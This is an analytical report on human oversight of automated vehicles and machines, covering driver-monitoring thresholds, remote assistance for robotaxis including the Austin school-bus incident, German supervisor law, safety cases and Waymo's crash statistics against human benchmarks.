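Cameras that follow the driver's eyes are better, but how well they work depends on their thresholds. Ford's system warned the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds could reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for more than 90% of the time without a warning. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and the system classed him as attentive.

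The car had warned the driver 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second warning he was still about 267 metres from the Honda, far enough to stop. The warnings may have briefly shifted his gaze, but they did not bring his attention back to driving.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets a stricter test for its top ratings. A car must warn the driver after three continuous seconds of looking away, or after a total of ten seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, which is over the ten-second limit.

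In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's camera recorded the driver as looking through the windshield. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another person sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held there, and the system classified his gaze as on the road every time. The driver had also been drinking, and Ford's eye-tracking system is not designed to detect drowsiness or impairment.

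Some drivers defeat monitoring on purpose. *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026), a Russian-language summary of an NBC News investigation, describes at least 43 videos of Tesla drivers asleep or otherwise distracted with autopilot on. Some wore sunglasses to keep the camera from tracking their eyes, and others blocked it with a doll's head or a photograph of themselves. One owner who admitted sleeping at the wheel explained that the system had improved. Videos posted online don't show how common this is, but the owner's explanation fits the usual account of overtrust, in which each uneventful trip gives the driver another reason not to watch and so makes a rare failure harder to catch.

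Stronger enforcement also creates risk. If a driver ignores all of Ford's warnings, the car slows to 10 km/h or stops, and doing either in a freeway lane endangers the traffic behind.

### One worker and several tractors

A worker at the edge of a field might oversee four driverless tractors, each moving at 2.5 m/s, by looking at each for ten seconds in turn. Each tractor would then travel 75 metres during the 30 seconds it goes unwatched. If a walker stepped out 20 metres ahead of one, the worker would probably be looking at another, so a stop button would give the walker little protection.

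John Deere's autonomous tractors stop by themselves at an obstacle, so a worker only has to judge the images. Because the tractor is standing still, taking two minutes to decide only delays the work. The worker still can't reliably catch a person whom the model misses, so the tractor's speed and sensors matter more than the size of the team.

Supervision can also fail when one worker has too many machines to watch. If each tractor stops four times an hour and each stop takes three minutes to check, four tractors take up 48 minutes of the worker's hour and five take up all of it. A worker with six tractors has a strong reason to press "continue" without looking properly.

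### Who takes the blame when supervision fails

Some critics argue that a supervisor is often there to be held responsible when things go wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In their view, a company keeps the benefits of automation, assigns someone to watch the machine, which people are known to do badly, and blames that person after an accident.

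The BlueCruise crashes partly fit this description. WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* reports that Ford's manual makes the driver responsible for watching the road at all times, but that a Ford commercial showed a mother in the driver's seat pretending to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence. Ford responded to the investigation by saying it had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" in BlueCruise (Skores 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*).

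The drivers were also at fault. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and speeding, and would have been to blame in any car. The San Antonio driver had plenty of time to react, and the NTSB concluded that he understood the system's limits. The NTSB named both drivers' failures as the probable causes, but listed weaknesses in Ford's system as contributing factors. A driver who looks away and a company that builds a monitor that a 0.2-second glance could satisfy can both be to blame. In the Benavides case, a Florida jury similarly divided responsibility between Tesla and a distracted driver.

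Defenders of supervision reply that it works when designers fit it to what people can do. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) gives this some support. It found that drivers used to systems that let them share the steering are more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers whose systems switch off when they try to steer. But a driver who is willing to take over may still fail to do so successfully. The Volvo study included different versions of the software, and the researchers could not tell whether the changes had affected how people used it.

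The warning must give slow drivers as well as average ones enough time to respond, and a car can give them more time by slowing down while it waits. The supervisor also needs real authority to stop the machine. A worker whose employer treats every needless stop as lost production will hesitate, and may stop the machine too late. A law that requires human oversight achieves little if the supervisor has neither the time nor the permission to intervene.

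Giving a person authority to override the machine also lets that person's mistakes through. In Texas, a Tesla driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding the car's driver-assistance system, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Obeying a command to stop without checking it is usually safer than doing the same with a command to speed up, so a designer can reasonably let the supervisor brake unconditionally but have the machine check commands to accelerate.

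## Remote assistance for driverless machines

The person who helps a driverless taxi works in an office, sometimes on another continent, and usually learns of a problem only when the car sends a request. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how this remote assistance works. Their replies describe the process well but leave out some of the most important numbers.

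### One request from start to finish

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, compared Aurora's remote assistants with the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. A truck that meets an unusual road closure sends a request, and an assistant suggests what to do. In Motional's letter, the robotaxi developer described a typical request from a car in a pick-up area with unfamiliar traffic controls:

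1. The car recognises that it can't resolve the situation and comes to a stop.
2. It sends the assistant a view from its outside cameras and sensors, with a plan for getting past.
3. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked area.
4. The automated driving system (ADS) checks that path against its surroundings at that moment, and follows it only if it detects no danger.
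5. If the assistant can't solve the problem, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and Motional may send someone to it.

Waymo's cars also send requests when they could safely go on alone, as an extra check. According to Waymo's letter, each request goes to an available assistant trained for that type of question, who answers in a few seconds on average. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and in the "vast majority" of cases solves it before the answer arrives. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggested a path, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to cross it.

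### Advice, remote driving and monitoring

The Australian National Transport Commission's *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (2024) distinguishes remote assistance from two other jobs that people do from a distance.

| | What the person does | Who steers and brakes | Effect of a slow connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Answers a question, or approves or suggests a path | The ADS | The car waits longer, or gets advice about a scene that has changed |
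| Remote driving | Drives from a console | The person | The person reacts late to hazards |
| Remote monitoring | Checks on the vehicle, its passengers or its cargo | The ADS | A problem on board goes unnoticed for longer |

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that described remote driving as part of its service. As a last resort, its staff can take control when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Some research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds is enough to make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in that time.

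Waymo says it has never used remote drivers, but it has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. It comes close to remote driving, since a person decides when the car moves.

Assistants also deal with the aftermath of crashes. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. An assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

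### The school bus in Austin

A remote assistant's answer can also lead a car to break the law. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports preliminary facts about one such case, and the agency is still investigating the cause.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside was driving east along East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The weather was clear and the road dry. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. No central barrier divides the road there, so Texas law required drivers approaching from either direction to stop.

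The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three others then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the answer came, another vehicle drove past in the lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

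The NTSB has not established why the assistant answered "No". Markey's staff asked whether a slow connection had shown the assistant old images. This seems unlikely, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off, and Waymo puts the typical delay to its American centres at 150 milliseconds. The assistant may have had a poor view, misread a clear one or selected the wrong answer.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. A car can do this when its own sensors detect the danger, as with Waymo's cyclist. In Austin, the path past the bus may well have been physically clear, in which case a check for collisions alone would not have stopped the car. The car had also sent the question because its own software had not resolved it, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

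A wrong "Yes" would only have made the car wait briefly, but the wrong "No" sent it past children boarding a bus. A designer could require a further check before a car moves off near a school bus, as with a supervisor's command to accelerate. This could be a second assistant's opinion or a clear reading from the car's own cameras.

In response to the NTSB's preliminary facts, Waymo said it appreciated the agency's work (Shepardson, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). Austin's school district had earlier asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and the company refused. When the NTSB opened its investigation in January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident Waymo was safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims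 Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026).

The lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety, since six vehicles passed this bus and none hit anyone. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly calculated that Waymo's record of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. He also warned against guessing the cause before the NTSB's final report, which he expected to take 12 to 24 months. In November 2026, when regulators began reviewing whether Waymo's school-bus recall had worked, the company said it had received no citations since March (Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)).

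### What the Senate inquiry learned

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies in the inquiry refused to reveal how often their vehicles need help. Markey's office argues that this hides how autonomous the vehicles really are.

Waymo called the figures trade secrets and added that a raw count of requests would be a poor measure of performance, because so many resolve themselves. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that companies don't measure requests in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Both objections are reasonable, but the companies could still report how often a vehicle could not continue until a person answered, and how long it waited. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This shows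 that the mix has changed, but not whether the total has fallen.

Waymo disclosed the most about staffing. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. The other six companies use only staff in the United States. Waymo's Philippine assistants need a local driving licence, not an American one, which Markey's office considers an unprecedented risk. Waymo replied that it trains them in American road rules and sends the hardest cases, such as collisions, to a team in the United States. The wrong answer in Austin came from an assistant in Michigan, so using only staff in the United States would not have prevented it.

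The companies' figures for the time a signal takes to travel one way also varied:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 milliseconds | Not given |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 milliseconds | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not given |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the assistant, 80 back | Not given |
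| Zoox | Not given | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's office fears that slow connections will leave assistants advising on an outdated scene, but concedes that no research has established what delay makes remote assistance unsafe. The companies reply that the vehicle does the driving throughout and can stop safely without an answer. Their argument is stronger for a stationary car, because an assistant who takes ten seconds to understand a scene adds far more delay than the extra tenth of a second from a connection to Manila. The wait for a free assistant could be even longer, but the inquiry obtained no figures for it.

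In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate. It also announced plans for a bill covering remote assistants' location and qualifications, connection delays and reporting.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

The waiting time depends on how many requests arrive and how many people are free to answer them. The following example is illustrative, since no company has published its request rate. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 vehicles, each sends one request every two hours, and each request takes an assistant one minute:

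3,000 vehicles × ½ request an hour × 1/60 hour = 25 assistants busy on average

A company that employed only 25 assistants would soon have a queue, because requests don't arrive evenly. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary as standard queueing formulas assume, vehicles on an ordinary day would wait an average of 47 seconds with 26 assistants and three seconds with 30.

They make little difference in an emergency that affects the whole fleet. If every vehicle started sending a request every 12 minutes, ten times the normal rate, the company would need 250 assistants. With 70, it could answer 70 requests a minute while 250 came in, and after about eight minutes 1,000 cars would be waiting. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue would eventually stop growing, but by then about 2,100 cars would be waiting, for half an hour each, and about 840 would be driving.

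On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer and added to the congestion.

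Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that it had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars ran without notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above normal, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

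SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in the same event, but this must count stops, since only 829 cars were there. It also reports 63 manual retrievals and at least three cars that hindered emergency services, one of which delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and at least one took 53 minutes to get a reply, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

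Waymo has not published the size of the surge, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was tenfold. But overwhelming the staff would not have required a tenfold rise across the whole fleet. If each of the 829 cars had sent a one-minute request every ten minutes, Waymo would have needed 83 assistants, more than the 70 or so it had on duty worldwide two months later.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's remedies fit that description. Staff now get an alert when requests to confirm dark signals jump, and they can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This removes much of the queue without extra staff, but the cars then cross more dark junctions relying only on the learned model. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small.

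### Germany's technical supervisor

American companies largely decide for themselves what a remote assistant must do, whereas German law defines a similar job. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act allows driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" (*Technische Aufsicht*) is available. The supervisor must be a person who can switch off the driving function from outside the vehicle and authorise manoeuvres.

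If a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes manoeuvres and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge them. The supervisor may approve one only if the data is good enough and the manoeuvre would not endanger anyone. The vehicle must also check the manoeuvre and must not carry it out if it would put people at risk. The supervisor must also switch off the driving function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, respond to warnings about the vehicle's technical condition, and contact the passengers after an emergency stop.

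Most of these duties begin with a signal from the vehicle, so the supervisor does not have to watch the road constantly. The Act sets no maximum number of vehicles for each supervisor. Its main effect is to turn a company's internal procedure into a legal duty held by a particular person. If a German supervisor wrongly waved a vehicle past a school bus, a court could ask whether the supervisor had breached the Act. This makes responsibility clearer, but the supervisor could become another moral crumple zone if the company has provided a bad camera view or too little time. The vehicle's keeper must therefore ensure that someone performs the supervisor's duties, and must insure that person against liability.

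Australia's National Transport Commission proposed putting the main duty on the company behind the driving system, with a supporting duty on each remote operator to take care. Unlike German law, the proposal would not have made remote assistance compulsory, but it would have required the work to take place in Australia, partly because Australian regulators have limited powers to investigate staff abroad.

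### One person and many machines

Waymo's figures from February 2026 imply about 43 cars for each remote assistant on duty, though not every car is on the road at once. Nobody could watch that many closely, since even four tractors are too many for one worker. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's assistants do not monitor vehicles continuously.

One person can assist many cars remotely, provided that the cars send the right requests. As with the tractors, a hazard that the model fails to detect prompts no request, so remote assistance is more useful for getting a stopped car moving again than for preventing a collision.

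Remote assistants also have to give good answers, even though they join each scene without having seen what led up to it and leave within seconds. Waymo judges its assistants on correctness and handling time, and immediately withdraws their certification after a mistake. The penalty encourages care, but measuring handling time may encourage haste. Working hours also vary by company. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked.

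Advice from remote operators is not always enough. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

Some politicians want to regulate the ratio of remote assistants to vehicles. San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo for its ratio, but the company's representatives declined to give it. A bill in Washington, DC, would let the city set a ratio, limit remote operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026).

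A fixed ratio of assistants to vehicles would be a crude safeguard. In the staffing example, one assistant for every 100 vehicles is plenty on a normal day, but the surge requires one for every 12. A limit on how long a vehicle may wait in traffic for an answer would address the danger more directly, if the company had to take vehicles off the road whenever it could not meet the limit. Zoox already does something similar voluntarily. It tracks how busy its assistants are and, when they are overloaded, brings in more staff, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of taxis available.

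## Showing that a machine is safe enough

Filters, supervisors and remote assistants each remove some danger, but a company still has to show that the remaining danger is acceptable. The most direct evidence is distance driven without serious harm. Evidence about deaths requires a very long distance, because American drivers kill someone only about once every 80 to 90 million miles.

### How many miles are enough

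Suppose a fleet causes deaths at random, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance that it covers n miles without a death is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a company needs a clean record so long that a fleet with rate r would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a common figure for American roads, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would show only that the fleet is no worse than the average driver. A fleet that is twice as safe has just a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

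Showing that a system is safer than average drivers takes even more testing. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.62 billion test kilometres for a highway with one fatal accident every 662 million kilometres. Over that distance, average drivers would have about ten fatal accidents, and a system with half their fatal accident rate would have about five.

Less severe crashes happen more often, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles. The last three rows of this table use the human rates that Waymo publishes for the cities where it operates.

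| Outcome | Average human rate | Miles needed with no event |
|---|---|---|
| Death (United States) | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deploys | 1.61 per million miles | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |

This is why most studies count injuries and airbag deployments. They rely on the assumption that a fleet with few injuries will also have few deaths. That is plausible, but a machine could avoid most ordinary crashes and still be prone to a rare, deadly kind.

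### Why a software update complicates the count

The formula assumes a constant rate, but a new software release can change that rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total as 170.7 million driverless miles in December 2025, and by June 2026 it had reached 271.3 million. At that pace, one release would have to stay in service unchanged for about a year and a half to reach 275 million miles, and companies update their software much more often than that.

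Zipper (2026) reports in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Koopman argued robotaxi companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version weakens the statistics and that most of the miles are recent anyway. It also says safety researchers routinely pool data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic emergency braking.

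Pooling miles across software versions is a fair way to measure what the fleet has done so far, but it can hide a bad release. Suppose a new version doubled Waymo's injury-crash rate and drove 10 million miles before anyone noticed. It would cause about seven extra injury crashes, but the rate for all 271 million miles would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.69 per million miles. Resetting the count to zero after each update, on the other hand, discards evidence about everything the update left alone. Someone therefore has to justify how much the old miles should count, based on what the update changed.

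### A safety case for stopping at school buses

A company uses a safety case to argue that its machine is safe enough. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and treats a system as safe when its risk falls below a tolerable level. Engineers cannot set that level alone, because it depends on what society will accept in a particular setting. Waymo therefore uses its safety case to judge whether a release is safe enough, and uses its crash record as a check afterwards rather than as proof.

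Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is the data or test results that bear on it, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A useful case also lists its assumptions and any evidence against it. This small example is an illustration, not Waymo's own case:

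| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In its operating domain, this release wrongly passes a stopped school bus in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters |
| Argument | The car recognises the bus and its signals, knows whether the law applies on that road, stops, and stays stopped until the signals go off |
| Evidence | About 3,000 varied encounters without a failure, on test tracks, in simulation and on the road with a safety driver |
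| Assumptions | The bus's signals work; the map shows which roads have a central barrier; remote assistants answer correctly |
| Counter-evidence | In Austin in January 2026, a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" and a Waymo car passed a bus with its stop arms out |

The figure of 3,000 comes from the same formula, with r at 1 in 1,000. A single failure would raise the number of encounters needed to about 4,700. The encounters also have to differ from one another, since 3,000 approaches to the same bus on the same sunny morning would test little more than one situation.

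The Austin incident undermines an assumption in the safety case rather than the evidence about the learned model, so more tests of the model would not fix the case. The company could require a second check before the car moves off, or add the assistants' error rate to the calculation. If assistants gave one wrong answer in 200 and the car asked for help at one bus in ten, the assistants' errors alone could cause an illegal pass in 1 in 2,000 encounters, which is half the allowed rate.

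Lee, Zhu and colleagues argue that AI makes safety cases harder to build in two ways. Older safety cases assume a system that stays the same after approval, while a model may change often, sometimes because an outside supplier has updated it. There may also be no agreed right answer to test against, so the safety case has to rely on a comparison, such as "no worse than the existing system". Driving also lacks an agreed right answer, which is partly why comparisons with human drivers matter so much. Their case study was of software that evaluates government tenders, so it did not test the method on a physical machine.

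### What three standards require

Three standards tell makers what such an argument should cover.

| Standard | What the maker has to do | A question it raises about school buses |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Build a safety case for the whole autonomous product, address a long list of topics, and have an independent assessor examine it | Does the argument cover remote assistants, repairs and updates? |
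| ISO 21448 (2022) | Look for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable | Can low sun or a parked van hide the stop arm? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Set safety requirements for AI components and their data, and argue that the components meet them throughout their life | Do the training images include enough buses with their stop arms out, at night and in rain? |

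ISO 26262 mostly deals with faults, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 adds cases where every part works as designed but the design cannot cope, or where people misuse the machine in foreseeable ways. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which the standards body ISO can issue before a full standard exists. None of the three requires a number of miles or sets a maximum crash rate. A company can follow them all and still reach the wrong conclusion about safety if its evidence is poor, so a lot depends on the assessor.

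### Scenarios and the credibility of a simulator

A scenario test describes a situation but leaves some variables open, such as the car's speed, its distance from a school bus, the lighting, and whether a van hides the bus's stop arm. Each combination of values is one test. Six variables with ten possible values each give a million tests, so engineers run most of them in simulation and repeat a sample on a track.

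Even a million tests leave untested settings between the tested ones. In one of Ghalan and colleagues' examples, trying ten strengths of bad weather at each of 133 points along a road would give 10^133 combinations. They instead used formal verification, calculating the limits of the steering directly from the network's parameters. This took minutes on one graphics processor, but it covered only blends of a clear image and a degraded one.

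To check whether a simulator resembles the road in the ways that matter to the model, engineers can stage the same event on a track and in the simulator, then compare what the sensors recorded, what the model detected and how the car moved. If the simulated car recognises a stop arm at 60 metres and the real car at 48, the simulator gives almost a second of extra warning at 30 miles per hour, so a narrow pass in simulation might be a failure on the road. Engineers should run this check on events they did not use to tune the simulator, and they should repeat it at night because good agreement in daylight does not guarantee good agreement in the dark.

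Images that look right can still mislead a model. Ghalan and colleagues first tried to produce fog with a physical formula. The results matched the simulator's own fog fairly well (0.848, where 1 is perfect), but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's version. Comparison with real fog is harder because the real images they considered came from separate drives in good and bad weather, and the camera's position and the scene also differed.

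Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in each driver's place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. If the simulation is sound, this is good evidence that the system avoids common human mistakes. But people caused all of these crashes, so they don't include mistakes that only a machine would make.

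### Models that take instructions

Vision-language-action models bring another hazard because a passenger may be able to instruct the car in ordinary words. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, one of the two models in the Safe2Drive tests. They listed nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and crossing an intersection, and worked out what could happen if the model obeyed a dangerous instruction in each. As in ordinary automotive practice, they rated each hazard by its severity, likelihood and how easily someone could control it.

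They also listed "safe events", in which the car should do as the passenger asks. From this analysis they made two reusable templates, one for arguing that a model rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts suitable ones.

Yu and colleagues did not rate the risks of the safe events, which seems a mistake. If a passenger shouts "stop" because a child has run behind a reversing car, refusing the command could kill the child.

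The safety case also covers only simulated driving, and SimLingo's frequent collisions in Safe2Drive are strong evidence against the case's top claim, that the model is sufficiently safe. The templates may help a company organise its argument but do not supply the evidence for it.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the largest public record of driverless road use. It covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas, all with no human driver in the car. The 95% confidence intervals in the last column below account only for chance variation and are calculated from approximate crash counts.

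| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 13 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and state mileage data for the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because, according to federal estimates, drivers never report 32% of them to the police.

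The human benchmark is based on crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100. A company's record includes every crash involving one of its cars, so it is comparable only to the crashed-vehicle rate. Using the crash rate instead would nearly halve the human figure.

The reduction varies by city and type of crash. For injury crashes it is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human benchmarks differ (6.71 and 2.49 per million miles). Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted from the benchmark. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of its injury total, with 88 compared with a predicted 169.

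### Independent analyses

IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including doubtful cases. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The ratio was 0.32, with a 95% range of 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

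Some of the detailed results are much weaker. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, but that figure is based on two crashes. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, and the estimate ranged from 62% lower to almost four times as high. In San Francisco, the rate for all police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower. The human rate used for comparison covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city, so the roads did not match well.

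*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. This requires no mileage data, so it can include companies that do not publish their miles. The single-vehicle share of driverless crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the striking vehicle about one-eighth as often as the struck one, while for human drivers the two are equally common. This comparison cannot show how often driverless cars crash, but the pattern agrees with the lower rates that IIHS found.

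Both studies depend on accounts that the operators wrote. Jang classified the accounts with a language model, which labeled 18% of the crashes with an airbag deployment as not reportable because the accounts didn't mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues guarded against this error by treating every recorded airbag deployment as reportable.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity research centre, told Zipper that Waymo's miles were mostly on urban streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and that comparing them with human driving was "not apples to apples". This is a good objection to comparisons with a national average. But The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than average, so Waymo looks better when compared with humans driving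 on the same streets. Waymo still cannot adjust that comparison for time of day, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. The record also provides no evidence about freeways, where Waymo later had to suspend its service.

Waymo's injury rate is lower than the human benchmark even without the correction for unreported human crashes. Removing the correction would lower the benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82%. A harsher comparison sets Waymo's rate of 0.67, which includes every alleged injury, against the uncorrected human rate of 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues found over wider areas. Waymo's rate would still be about 55% lower.

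Insurance claims offer a check that does not rely on police reports. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with only drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the human drivers' cars explains little of the gap.

The evidence on deaths is still thin. Zipper reported that Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles but was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said this rate is higher than the average driver's, which is one death per 80 million miles. But that comparison mixes the two units described above, because Waymo's figure counts fatal crashes and the human figure counts deaths. The Argument calculated that human drivers are involved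 in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, compared with once every 64 million for Waymo.

Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths, compared with about 1.6 expected for average drivers over the same distance. There are too few deaths for either method to establish whether Waymo's rate is below the human average. Even at 271 million miles, only a record with no deaths would have shown at 95% confidence that it was. Koopman estimates that a clear answer will take around 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it does not yet have enough.

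Empty cars also lower the number of injuries, since nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had no occupants, and Jang calculated that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash causes an injury. Waymo answers that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The 82% reduction in airbag crashes strongly supports its position. If half of all Waymo's miles are empty, it has about 1.35 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger. That is still 64% below the benchmark, although the benchmark covers all drivers, not just taxis.

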